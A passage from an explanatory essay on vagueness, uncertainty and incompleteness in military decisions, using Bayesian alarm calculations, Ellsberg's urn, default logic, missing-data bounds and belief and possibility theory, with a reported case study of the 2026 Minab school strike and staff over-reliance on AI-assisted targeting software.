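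These figures depend on the bell curve being accurate even for very unusual readings, of which designers have the fewest examples. Sunlight glinting off high cloud may be far brighter than the curve for ordinary ground and cloud would allow. The actual false-alarm rate could then be much higher than the rate in the table.

### One alarm and two priors

The middle row of the table roughly describes a detector that catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 checks made when there is no attack. These rounder figures are also invented. Even with a detector this accurate, an alarm could easily be false if attacks are rare enough.

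The probability that an alarm is real depends on the prior, which is the chance that an attack is under way at any given check. If the prior is one in a million, a billion checks will include about 1,000 made during an attack, and the detector will raise the alarm in 990 of them. It will also give about 100,000 false alarms in the remaining checks. Only 990 of roughly 101,000 alarms are real, so the posterior probability of an attack, given an alarm, is about 1 per cent.

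Now let the prior be one in 1,000. A million checks will include 1,000 made during an attack, again with 990 correct alarms, but only about 100 false ones. The posterior is now 990 out of 1,090, or about 91 per cent. Bayes' rule, written for probabilities instead of odds, gives the same results:

posterior = (0.99 × prior) ÷ (0.99 × prior + 0.0001 × (1 − prior))

An alarm from this detector is equally likely to be real or false if the prior is about 1 in 9,900. With a lower prior the alarm is probably false, and with a higher one it is probably real.

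An event's base rate is the proportion of all cases in which it occurs. "One false alarm in 10,000 checks" means that the probability of an alarm is 1 in 10,000 if there is no attack. The probability that there is no attack, given an alarm, also depends on the base rate, and is 99 per cent with the lower prior and 9 per cent with the higher one. Someone who overlooks the base rate may confuse the two probabilities and conclude that an alarm has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false.

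If each check covers one hour, a prior of one in a million means one attack every 114 years on average, and a prior of one in 1,000 means one about every six weeks. The detector would give a false alarm roughly every fourteen months. The lower prior might suit an officer in a quiet year, and the higher one an officer who expects war within a month or two. Using the same detector and calculating correctly, the first officer would conclude that the alarm was almost certainly false, and the second that it was very probably real.

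A crisis may also change the false-alarm rate, for instance because both sides are moving and testing more of their forces. If false alarms became ten times as common, the second officer's posterior would fall from 91 to about 50 per cent. She would need to know about the increase before the alarm, and she could not learn of it from a rate measured in peacetime.

No record can show which officer has the right prior. Sixty years without a missile attack are compatible with no risk at all, but a risk of almost 5 per cent every year would still have a one in twenty chance of producing such a run. Even an exact yearly average would not give the risk for a particular hour of a particular crisis. The officers have to rely on their judgement of the adversary, so the prior is what Knight called an estimate.

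### Ellsberg's urn

One way to deal with an unknown probability is to make a best guess and treat it as known. Knight himself thought that the man who knew nothing about the proportions in the urn would have to bet as if the chances were equal. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Daniel Ellsberg (1961) found that many people do not behave like this.

In his best-known example, an urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody will draw one ball at random. A player first chooses between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV:

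| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg reports that people very often preferred I to II and IV to III. Bets I and IV are attractive because the number of winning balls is known, 30 out of 90 for I and 60 for IV. For bet II it could be anywhere from 0 to 60, and for bet III anywhere from 30 to 90.

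No set of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who prefers bet I to bet II because it is more likely to win must think red is more probable than black. Someone who prefers bet IV to bet III for the same reason must think "black or yellow" is more probable than "red or yellow" and, since yellow is in both, that black is more probable than red. Changing the size of the prize does not remove the contradiction.

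The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage had made central to his theory of rational decision. Under this principle, a choice between two options should not depend on outcomes that are the same for both. Bets I and II pay the same if the ball is yellow, and so do bets III and IV. Apart from the yellow column, the second choice is identical to the first, so anyone who prefers I to II should prefer III to IV.

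Some people followed the principle, including the economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu. Others violated it and kept their choices after thinking them over, including Savage when Ellsberg last asked him. This makes it harder to defend the principle by saying that they had made a mistake and would correct it once they saw the conflict.

Ellsberg collected these answers informally, so they do not show how common the pattern is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), many participants in later experiments made the same choices, though some studies found the pattern to be rarer than people usually assume. The encyclopedia also reports Al-Najjar and Weinstein's rival explanation that players may be suspicious of the urn because, in ordinary life, a person who offers a bet may know something they don't or be able to manipulate the odds. If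 so, their choices could be compatible with ordinary probabilities. A warning officer has good reason for a similar suspicion, because an adversary may be trying to deceive the sensors.

Ellsberg thought that people were responding to the quality of their information, which he called its ambiguity (he did not mean a word with two meanings). Ambiguity depends on the amount of information, its type, its reliability and whether it is consistent. It can be high even when there is plenty of evidence, if the evidence conflicts or its relevance is doubtful. One of his examples of a highly ambiguous question is what tactics an unfamiliar opponent will use. The two officers must judge something similar when they choose a prior.

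According to RAND's summary of Ellsberg's paper, many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest. That does not prove they are right to do so. But the urn example shows that careful people can distinguish a known chance of one third from a best guess of one third, a difference that the number alone does not express.

### Keeping the whole range

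An alternative is to use a set of probabilities instead of a single one, an approach generally called imprecise probabilities. Several statisticians and philosophers have developed it, and one of the most influential versions is in a 1991 book by the statistician Peter Walley.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a set to a committee whose members together represent one person's beliefs. Each member has a precise probability for every statement and updates it by Bayes' rule when new evidence arrives. The lowest and highest probabilities that members give a statement are its lower and upper probabilities. For Ellsberg's urn, all members give red a probability of one third, while their probabilities for black range from 0 to two thirds. The range alone doesn't show that a member who gives black a high probability must give yellow a correspondingly low one, because the two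 always add up to two thirds.

The warning officers can do the same with the prior. If they cannot rule out any value between one in a million and one in 1,000, they update every value in that range. After the alarm, the probability of an attack ranges from about 1 to 91 per cent.

This does not mean that every value between 1 and 91 per cent is equally likely, or that 46 per cent is a sensible compromise. To say either, the officers would need a second set of probabilities for how likely each prior was to be correct. Smets warns that this leads to an infinite regress, because they could then ask how sure they were of the second set, and so on.

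Before the alarm, the officers' probabilities differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so they could easily have thought their disagreement unimportant. The alarm multiplied everyone's odds by the same factor, 9,900, and turned a difference between two tiny probabilities into one between "almost certainly not" and "very probably". Without the alarm, the probabilities would have fallen to between one in 100 million and one in 100,000. A second alarm of the same quality would raise them to between 99 and almost 100 per cent, but only if its errors were independent of the first alarm's, and sensors that agree may share a fault.

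A set of probabilities can also distinguish between balanced evidence and absent evidence. In the encyclopedia's example, one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and nobody has tossed a second coin or knows whether it is biased. A person who must give one number for the probability of heads will probably say 0.5 for both. With imprecise probabilities, she can say 0.5 for the first coin and "anything from 0 to 1" for the second.

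However, the width of the range does not reliably measure how much evidence there is. If two equally trustworthy witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, the range is wide because their evidence conflicts, even though there is more evidence than for a coin nobody has seen. The officers also have to choose both limits of the range. Raising the upper limit from one in 1,000 to one in 100 would raise the upper posterior from 91 to 99 per cent. The officers now have two difficult judgements to make instead of one, although each is easier to defend than an exact prior.

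### Whether a rational person must have one prior

Many Bayesians hold that a rational person always has a single prior, even if she has trouble stating it. Their main argument is about betting. De Finetti's school defines a person's probability for an event as the price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. If her prices break the rules of probability, an opponent can exploit her with a Dutch book, a combination of bets that guarantees her a loss. For example, if she pays 60 cents for a ticket on black and 60 cents for a ticket on "not black", she spends $1.20 and is certain to receive only $1.

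The Dutch book argument shows that if a person names prices at which she would either buy or sell, those prices must obey the rules of probability, but not that she must name such a price for everything. An officer who puts the probability of an attack between 1 and 91 per cent could buy a ticket on it for less than 1 cent, sell one for more than 91 cents, and refuse to trade at any price in between. Nobody can make a Dutch book against her at these prices.

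A warning officer can choose without having settled what she believes. A Bayesian can object that she cannot refuse to choose, that waiting is in effect a bet that the alarm is false, and that one can infer her beliefs from what she does. But the philosopher Mark Kaplan distinguishes indifference, in which someone has decided that two options are equally good, from indecision, in which she has not decided how they compare. If she is indifferent, an extra dollar on either option will settle her choice, but if she is undecided it may not.

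Bayesians have a better answer in the case of the two coins. They can give both coins a 50 per cent probability of heads and still show that new evidence changes the two probabilities by different amounts. In a standard calculation that starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely, a single head raises the probability of heads on the next toss to 67 per cent for the untested coin, but only to 50.5 per cent for the coin with 50 heads in 100 tosses. A single prior can therefore carry information about how firmly the evidence supports it. According to the encyclopedia, this is true but does not justify a preference for betting on the familiar coin, because both bets still have the same expected value.

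It is harder for the Bayesian to justify a single prior when there is so little evidence. An old rule, the Principle of Insufficient Reason, gives equal probability to alternatives when there is no reason to favour any of them, but the result depends on how one lists the alternatives. If the list is "attack" and "no attack", the probability of an attack is one half. Splitting "no attack" into "fire", "sunlight" and "fault" lowers it to one quarter, although nobody has learned anything. Both values are far too high for an ordinary hour, and either would lead the officer to treat the first alarm as practically proof of war. Smets calls the principle "a very dangerous tool" and says that very few people still defend it.

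Some Bayesians do not need such a rule, because they allow a person to start from any prior that is consistent with her evidence. This position is coherent, but it does not settle the two officers' disagreement, because it permits both priors. Critics of the single prior see this as a sign that the exact number adds something the evidence does not contain. The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, argued that a person may refuse to name a number because she clearly judges that it would be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the available evidence. An officer who reports a 1 per cent chance of attack without stating her prior claims to know more than she does.

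In practice, a careful Bayesian can repeat the calculation with several priors and show the commander the same range, from 1 to 91 per cent. The two sides would still disagree about whether one value in that range is the officer's real degree of belief. The Bayesian has the advantage that a single probability fits directly into the usual rule for weighing the consequences of each action, while a range needs a further rule for choosing.

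## Incompleteness: when relevant evidence is missing

An officer bases her probability estimate, whether a single number or a range, on the evidence she has. Her information is incomplete if it lacks relevant evidence or leaves out a possible explanation. She may still feel sure, since people who have heard only one side of a story are often very confident.

Sometimes nobody obtained the evidence, for instance because an adversary jammed the radar or cloud covered the missile field. In other cases a record exists but is out of date. In the mid-2010s, some American targeting data for places such as Syria were 10 or 20 years old, according to a former senior intelligence official in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), which carries Bloomberg reporting. Sometimes somebody knows a fact, and may even have written it down,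 but it never reaches the person who has to decide. In November 1979, for example, nobody had told the NORAD operators about the simulation.

A lost reading usually leaves a visible gap, such as a blank patch on a radar screen, and the operator can ask what it might hide. An outdated record leaves no gap because the old information is still there. A fact that never arrived also leaves no gap, unless the operator was expecting a report. A lost reading requires another sensor, and an outdated record requires somebody to look again. The NORAD operators needed only a telephone call to get the fact they were missing.

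### The weight of evidence

In *A Treatise on Probability*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) pointed out that new evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but always adds to the amount of evidence behind it, which he called the weight of the argument. A probability of 0.5 for heads has much more weight after a hundred tosses of the coin than before the first.

Suppose an analyst puts the probability that a certain building is military at 90 per cent. She may be relying only on an old list whose entries have proved correct nine times out of ten, or she may have last week's satellite images, intercepted radio traffic and a report from somebody who walked past, mixed evidence that on balance supports the same figure. In the first case, a single photograph could overturn her estimate. If a playground is 200 times as likely beside a civilian building as beside a military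 one, seeing one would lower the probability from 90 to about 4 per cent. In the second case, a new photograph is less likely to change the estimate so much, because she has already examined images of the site.

Probability and weight can therefore move in opposite directions. If new evidence lowers the analyst's probability from 90 to 50 per cent, she may feel that she knows less, although she has more evidence.

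Keynes was unsure how important weight is, and he saw no clear rule for when to stop collecting evidence. He described weight both as the amount of relevant evidence and as how complete that evidence is, and the two do not always agree. An analyst who discovers that a compound contains six buildings instead of one has more evidence, but she has also learned that she knows nothing about five of them. Completeness is the more useful idea here, but judging it requires some notion of what is missing, which an outdated list does not supply.

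### Conclusions that one more fact can overturn

In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when somebody adds more premises. Logicians call this property monotonicity. Everyday reasoning from typical cases lacks it, as with the bird that turns out to be an ostrich. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter (1980), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, gave such reasoning an exact form. His default rules have three parts:

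prerequisite : justification ÷ conclusion

The line means that if the prerequisite holds, and the justification is consistent with everything else the reasoner believes, the reasoner may draw the conclusion. In the simplest rules, the justification and the conclusion are the same statement. With such a rule, a planner's program could conclude that a building in a military compound is military, as long as that is consistent with the program's other information.

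If the program is told that building 7 stands in a military compound, it will conclude that building 7 is military. If it is then told that building 7 is a school and that a school is not a military building, the supposition that building 7 is military becomes inconsistent with its other beliefs. The rule no longer applies, and the program withdraws the conclusion. The program had reached that conclusion only because it lacked a fact. Its reasoning contained no faulty step, and the building does stand in the compound.

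The consistency test covers only the data the program has. If the word "school" is stored on a different computer, the program will find no inconsistency. Bläsius and Siekmann therefore say that a program cannot detect such errors by itself.

Default rules can also conflict. Suppose a second rule lets the program conclude that a building with a playground is civilian, and building 7 has a playground. Reiter's logic then allows two sets of beliefs, which he called extensions. The building is military in one and civilian in the other, and the logic provides no basis for choosing between them. A designer can give one rule priority, but displaying both extensions at least shows the analyst that the rules conflict.

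Two years earlier, in *On Closed World Data Bases*, Reiter had described a related shortcut, the closed-world assumption, which treats a statement as false if the database does not imply it. Travellers use it when they conclude that there is no flight at noon because the timetable does not list one. This works because airlines list all their flights. Similarly, a military no-strike list names hospitals, schools and other protected sites, but treating every unlisted building as unprotected is safe only if the list is complete.

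Planners cannot give up defaults, because a planner who had to rule out every possible exception before calling a building military would never finish. But people can choose which way the default runs. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that deals with international armed conflicts sets one in favour of civilians. If there is doubt about whether a school is serving a military purpose, the attacker must presume that it is not. This presumption takes effect only when there is doubt, so it does not protect a school that the attacker has never heard of.

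### When silence is evidence

Absence of evidence is sometimes evidence of absence. By Bayes' rule, a missing signal lowers the probability of an attack if the signal is less likely to be missing during an attack than without one. Suppose an officer thinks an attack is as likely as not after a satellite alarm, then sees an empty radar screen. Three minutes after the supposed launch, the radar could not yet have detected any missiles, so the probability of an attack stays at 50 per cent. Suppose that after twenty minutes the radar would show a real attack 95 per cent of the time, and would be empty 99 per cent of the time if there were none. An empty screen then lowers the probability to about 5 per cent. But if the attacker has missiles that can evade this radar 70 per cent of the time, an empty screen lowers it only to about 41 per cent.

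The same calculation applies to a database. Suppose the analyst gives a building a 10 per cent chance of being a school, then finds no note of civilian use in its file. If staff re-examine every site each year and would have noted a school 95 per cent of the time, the chance that it is a school falls to about 1 in 180. If nobody has updated the file since before any school there would have opened, the note would be missing either way, and the chance is still 1 in 10. Before treating the missing note as evidence that the building is not a school, the analyst needs to know when somebody last checked the file and whether that person could change it.

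### Twenty jammed tracks

Missing data can distort statistics as well as single judgements. Suppose an air-defence centre tracks 100 aircraft by radar. It identifies 80 of them, and 8 of these are hostile. Jamming prevents it from identifying the other 20. The commander wants to know what share of all 100 aircraft is hostile.

The answer depends on why the identifications are missing. In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), the statistician Donald Rubin worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the gaps. His work led to a classification with three categories.

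Data are missing completely at random if the chance of a gap does not depend on the data, observed or unobserved. This would be the case if the interference struck aircraft at random. The 20 jammed tracks would then be like the other 80, apart from chance variation. Since 8 out of 80 is 10 per cent, the best estimate for all 100 would also be 10 per cent.

Data are, confusingly, called missing at random if the chance of a gap depends only on things the analyst has observed. Suppose that all the jamming is near the border. The centre has identified 10 of the 30 aircraft there, and 4 of these are hostile. It has identified all 70 aircraft elsewhere, and 4 of those are hostile too. If jamming near the border affects hostile and harmless aircraft alike, about 40 per cent of the 20 jammed aircraft should be hostile, which is 8. The total is then 16 hostile aircraft out of 100. The estimate of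 10 per cent was too low because it did not account for location.

Data are missing not at random if the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, even after the analyst accounts for all the observed data. This could happen if hostile aircraft carry the jammers. The identified aircraft are then a poor guide to the others, and all 20 could be hostile.

The commander cannot tell from the 80 identified tracks which category applies, because they are compatible with all three. The economist Charles Manski, in work that he drew together in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003), therefore began with what the data imply without any assumption about the gaps:

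lowest share = identified hostile ÷ all = 8 ÷ 100 = 8 per cent

highest share = (identified hostile + unidentified) ÷ all = (8 + 20) ÷ 100 = 28 per cent

The range is 20 percentage points wide because 20 per cent of the tracks are missing. Following more aircraft does not narrow the range if the same proportion is jammed. With 10,000 tracks, 8,000 of them identified and 800 of those hostile, the range is still 8 to 28 per cent. The estimate of 10 per cent could have a very narrow margin of error, but that margin would allow only for chance variation, not for the possibility that the jammed aircraft differ from the identified ones.

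| Assumption about the 20 jammed aircraft | Hostile share of all 100 |
|---|---|
| Like the 80 identified ones | 10 per cent |
| Like the identified ones in the same area | 16 per cent |
| Hostile at least as often as the 80 identified ones | 10 to 28 per cent |
| No more than half are hostile | 8 to 18 per cent |
| None | 8 to 28 per cent |

People who need a decision often find such ranges too wide to be useful. Manski replies that stronger assumptions narrow the range but make the conclusion less credible, and that the table lets the commander see which assumption is responsible for the narrowing. Sometimes the widest range is enough to decide. If she would call for reinforcements only when more than 30 per cent were hostile, she does not need to narrow it. If her limit is 15 per cent, she has to find out more about the jammed aircraft, perhaps by sending a patrol to inspect a few.

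The range also applies only to the group as a whole. Based on the data alone, the probability that any one jammed aircraft is hostile could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. A crew that applies the average of 10 per cent to that aircraft is making the assumption in the first row of the table, perhaps without noticing.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The missing information may be a single line in a database about one building. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south-east of the country. Teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were calling parents to pick up their children.

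Nobody has established a final death toll. According to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), the research group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media reported 168. Eleven days after the strike, The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) attributed a toll of at least 175 to the same media, and the Los Angeles Times article reports nearly 200.

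The school building had once been part of a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's ideological military force, but satellite images showed its conversion. The Post and experts it consulted found in the images that a wall had separated the building from the base since 2015, and that it had separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. Amnesty International's analysis, which Military Times cites, dates the wall to between 2013 and 2016. Images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. The school also had its own website.

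An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and entered a remark in a digital tool. People who described the Pentagon's inquiry to Bloomberg said that the tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and that the remark never reached a commander. Colleagues reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but none of them updated the database. An official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school, but some reports say only that the analyst noted "changes".

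The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in corrections. The US Government Accountability Office judged it inadequate in 2020, but its replacement is years behind schedule. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, analysts needed more than a year to update several thousand old targets there.

Most headlines blamed outdated intelligence, and the database entry was certainly out of date. But the imagery that targeting officials used may have been recent enough to show a school. It was seven years old, according to a New York Times report cited in the Los Angeles Times article. That would date it to about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the football pitch were already there. If so, the pictures may have been filed under a label that gave the planners no reason to look for a school. More recent images would have helped only if somebody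 had checked them for one.

It is unclear what the planners thought the building was. The Los Angeles Times article describes the site's old classification as a naval facility. One of the Post's sources said the building was on the list as a factory, and another knew of an arms depot in the same area. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, according to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. But the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, as Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports. This suggests the error was in the information rather than in the missile's flight.

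### A thousand targets in a day

The fullest account of how the error went uncorrected comes from an investigation that Bloomberg published in autumn 2026, based on accounts from officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. According to the summary in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, the collapse of diplomatic talks forced planners to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. American forces then struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every minute and a half. If a review of 1,000 targets were 99.8 per cent accurate, it would still leave two mistakes.

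Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, legal advisers and commanders all reviewed the target, and investigators reportedly found that confidence in its military classification was high throughout. In Keynes's terms, the probability was high but the weight of evidence was low. Each reviewer could see that the entry was consistent with the rest of the file, but the file did not contain the analyst's remark. Their agreement therefore added much less support for the classification than the number of reviewers suggests.

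American doctrine includes a further check called target vetting, in which officials examine new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. The doctrine calls it optional, although a former senior intelligence official said it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the first day of a war. Central Command, which ran the campaign, vetted targets beforehand. Either the vetting did not include this building or it did not correct the entry.

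Some of the people who might have asked a different question were no longer there. Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and Bloomberg reported that nobody from the team reviewed the site. The Pentagon had also shrunk the office that was updating the no-strike lists. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told the Associated Press that the list was well known to be out of date.

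His remark is relevant to a disagreement about blame. The UN mission concluded that the United States had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object, and that the attack was a war crime. The US State Department rejected the findings. The mission's conclusion can be consistent with reports that everyone was confident about the target, because people can be confident about each entry in a list and still know that the list as a whole is unreliable. The published evidence does not show whether the officers who approved this strike knew the list was unreliable.

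### The software's part

Planners worked with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence on one screen. According to The Washington Post, it also suggested and ranked targets for the campaign, with the help of Anthropic's language model Claude. Bloomberg's sources say that some staff at Central Command relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag old or contradictory intelligence, which it did not do for the school. Such an expectation is dangerous because a planner who believes the software would have warned her about an outdated entry will take the lack of a warning as a sign that the entry is current.

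Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing indicates a fault in its software. According to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told CBS News that Bloomberg's reporting was wrong and that human error was the likely cause, but he advised waiting for the final investigation.

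Former military officials had taken a similar view in March. In Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, they blame the people who compile target lists over many years and who missed the changes or failed to record them. Albergotti argues that a machine would probably not have made this mistake, since a closer comparison of satellite images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. A former defence official told the Post that he would be surprised if the site had not been on a target list long before Maven. If he is right, the software was not the original source of the target.

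These replies address only the charge that a machine decided to bomb a school, for which no evidence has appeared. Bloomberg's account makes a different charge, about what people expected of the machine. A program can work as its maker intended while its users believe it performs a check it was never built to perform.

Nearly all of this comes from anonymous officials, and many of the later articles repeat Bloomberg, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Central Command received the inquiry's report in April. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. As of 22 November, the government had not stated the causes of the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026),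 a Russian page relaying an article from The Atlantic. While the report remains unpublished, the lack of public evidence against the software is only weak evidence that it was not at fault.

Since the strike, Palantir has added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for anything that might disqualify it. Such a tool could have found the analyst's 2019 remark only if somebody had connected the tool to the system where the remark was written. It could have found the school's website without that connection if somebody had set it to search the internet.

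## Telling the three apart and representing them together

Palantir's new tools look for missing information, which is the right remedy for an incomplete file. They would not help an officer who has every relevant record and still cannot tell a rocket plume from a sunlit cloud, and no record could tell her where "imminent" begins. The three defects need different remedies:

- Vagueness calls for a decision about meaning, such as how close an attack must be to count as imminent.
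- Uncertainty calls for more discriminating evidence, meaning evidence that is much more probable in one of the possible states than in the others.
- Incompleteness calls for the missing item, which may be a record, a report or an explanation that nobody has considered.

Anyone stuck on a question can therefore imagine receiving each remedy in turn, and ask which of them would change the answer.

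### One radar track with all three defects

Suppose an air-defence crew has orders to report any "hostile aircraft approaching the base". Its radar shows an object flying at 800 kilometres an hour on a straight path that will pass 15 kilometres from the base. The crew thinks the object is either an airliner or a strike aircraft.

The crew is uncertain whether the aircraft is an airliner or a strike aircraft. Measuring its speed again would not help, because both can fly at 800 kilometres an hour. The transponder, a device that answers a radar signal with the aircraft's identity, gives better evidence. Suppose that 95 per cent of airliners answer and only 5 per cent of strike aircraft do. If the crew thinks the two equally likely and gets no answer, the probability of a strike aircraft rises from 50 to 95 per cent.

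"Approaching" is vague. Even when the crew knows the path exactly, it cannot say whether passing at 15 kilometres counts as approaching. Someone with the authority has to set a distance, and can do so months before any crisis.

The crew's information is also incomplete, because its list of possible aircraft leaves out decoy drones, which never answer. If the crew had considered all three kinds of aircraft equally likely, the silence would have meant a 47.5 per cent probability of a strike aircraft and a 50 per cent probability of a decoy. The transponder check was good evidence, but the crew could use it only to compare the explanations on its list. A civilian controller may also know of a nearby airliner with a broken transponder, and the crew could find this out by telephone.

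The test does not always pick out a single defect. The controller's information would fill a gap in the crew's data and also reduce their uncertainty. Incompleteness and uncertainty can still occur separately. The result of a fair coin toss is uncertain beforehand even if no relevant information is missing. The reviewers of the target in Minab reportedly felt little uncertainty, although the analyst's remark was missing from their file.

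### The same words in other classifications

Smets treats imprecision as essentially a property of the data, and uncertainty as a property of the person or program judging them. "Between 3 and 7 objects" is imprecise whoever reads it, but two officers may differ in how strongly they believe that there are five. Precision also depends on the purpose. In one of his examples, "Sue is born in 1914" is precise enough for someone who wants her age in years, but not for someone who wants the date of her next birthday.

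Smets counts vague statements as imprecise, so he groups "the path passes 10 to 20 kilometres from the base" with "the path approaches the base", although a better radar can narrow the first and only a decision about what counts as approaching can sharpen the second. He has no separate category for incompleteness and treats lack of information as the cause of uncertainty. This division is useful for choosing the mathematics. If one radar puts an object 41 to 49 kilometres away, another puts it at 45 to 52, and both are right, it must be 45 to 49 kilometres away. Finding that range requires no degrees of belief, which are needed only to estimate where in the range the object probably is.

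In a 2013 review of multisensor data fusion (combining data from several sensors), Khaleghi and colleagues list vagueness, ambiguity and incompleteness as forms of imprecision and treat uncertainty as a separate category. Under this classification, "incomplete" describes a defective piece of data, such as a track without an altitude, and a missing explanation has no obvious place.

"Uncertainty" can also be used more broadly, to include vagueness. In *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories*, a 1988 conference paper put online in 2013, Dubois and Prade (2013) adopt a definition of vagueness as "uncertainty about meaning". A designer who reads that a method "handles uncertainty" therefore has to check whether it handles vagueness, incompleteness or uncertainty in the narrower sense.

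### Belief functions

The probabilities of the possible states must add up to 1. An officer who gives "hostile" a probability of 0.5 must therefore give "not hostile" 0.5, whether she knows nothing about the track or knows that 500 of 1,000 similar tracks were hostile.

Using one half to express ignorance also causes contradictions. In Dubois and Prade's example of a horse race, someone equally ignorant of whether horse 4 will win and whether an even-numbered horse will win might give both a probability of one half. But the second statement includes the first, so the probability that another even-numbered horse wins is the difference between them, which is zero. This rules out horses 2 and 6 without any evidence against them. A probability theorist would reply that one should list the horses before assigning probabilities. Dubois and Prade accept this for dice, but say that an expert building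 a knowledge base often does not know all the alternatives and may later discover new ones.

The statistician Arthur Dempster laid the groundwork for another approach in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed it in a 1976 book. In their theory, evidence can support a set of states without dividing that support among the members. The support is called mass, and all the masses add up to 1. Denœux (2020) explains that one can construct these masses by comparing the evidence to a randomly coded message, whose meaning depends on chance.

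For instance, suppose an identification device works 60 per cent of the time and otherwise produces output that has nothing to do with the aircraft. It now reports "hostile". There is a 0.6 chance that the report means what it says and a 0.4 chance that it means nothing. The officer therefore puts a mass of 0.6 on "hostile" and 0.4 on "hostile or not hostile". She puts none on "not hostile", because she has no evidence for it. Two numbers then describe each statement:

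belief = total mass of the sets in which the statement is certainly true

plausibility = total mass of the sets in which the statement could be true = 1 − belief in its opposite

"Hostile" has a belief of 0.6 and a plausibility of 1. "Not hostile" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.4.

The same method can represent a sensor that recognises a type of aircraft but not its owner. Suppose the evidence puts a mass of 0.5 on "hostile", 0.3 on "military, of either side" and 0.2 on "any aircraft":

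| Aircraft | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Friendly military | 0 | 0.5 |
| Civil | 0 | 0.2 |

The belief that the aircraft is military, whichever side it belongs to, is 0.8. The officer does not have to invent a way to divide the 0.3 between the two sides.

An officer with no evidence puts the whole mass on "hostile or not hostile", so her belief in each possibility is 0 and the plausibility of each is 1. An officer with the record of a thousand tracks puts 0.5 on "hostile" and 0.5 on "not hostile", so belief and plausibility are both 0.5 for each. Belief and plausibility can serve as lower and upper probabilities, although Dubois and Prade point out that not every such range comes from a belief function.

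### Possibility theory

Zadeh introduced possibility theory in 1978, partly to deal with information that arrives in vague words. It gives every state a degree of possibility from 0 to 1, and at least one state must have a degree of 1. The rules for a statement are:

possibility = the highest degree among the states in which the statement is true

necessity = 1 − the possibility of the opposite

Suppose a coastguard reports by telephone that a "fast" aircraft has passed. A speed's grade of membership in "fast" rises evenly from 0 at 400 kilometres an hour to 1 at 800. If the listener knows nothing else about the speed, that grade becomes the possibility that the aircraft was flying at that speed, so 600 has a possibility of 0.5. The statement "faster than 500" has a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0.75, because the highest possibility of any speed up to 500 is 0.25. "Faster than 800"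 also has a possibility of 1 but a necessity of 0, which means that the report is fully compatible with such a speed but does nothing to establish it.

The membership grade and the degree of possibility have the same value but different meanings. If somebody has measured the speed at 600, then 0.5 is the degree to which "the aircraft is fast" is true. If somebody has heard only the word "fast", then 0.5 is the degree to which a speed of 600 is possible, and the statement "the speed is 600" is still either true or false.

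Complete ignorance means that every state has a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0, which no 50:50 probability can express. But possibility theory has a blind spot where probability does well. One of the two statements "hostile" and "not hostile" must always have a possibility of 1. If a thousand past tracks favour neither, both must have it, exactly as if there were no evidence:

| What the officer knows | Probability of hostile | Belief in hostile and in not hostile | Possibility of hostile and of not hostile |
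|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Half of 1,000 similar tracks were hostile | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |

Only belief functions distinguish the two rows. More evidence about this kind of aircraft could help the officer in the first row, but the officer in the second needs evidence about this particular aircraft.

### Zadeh's counterexample

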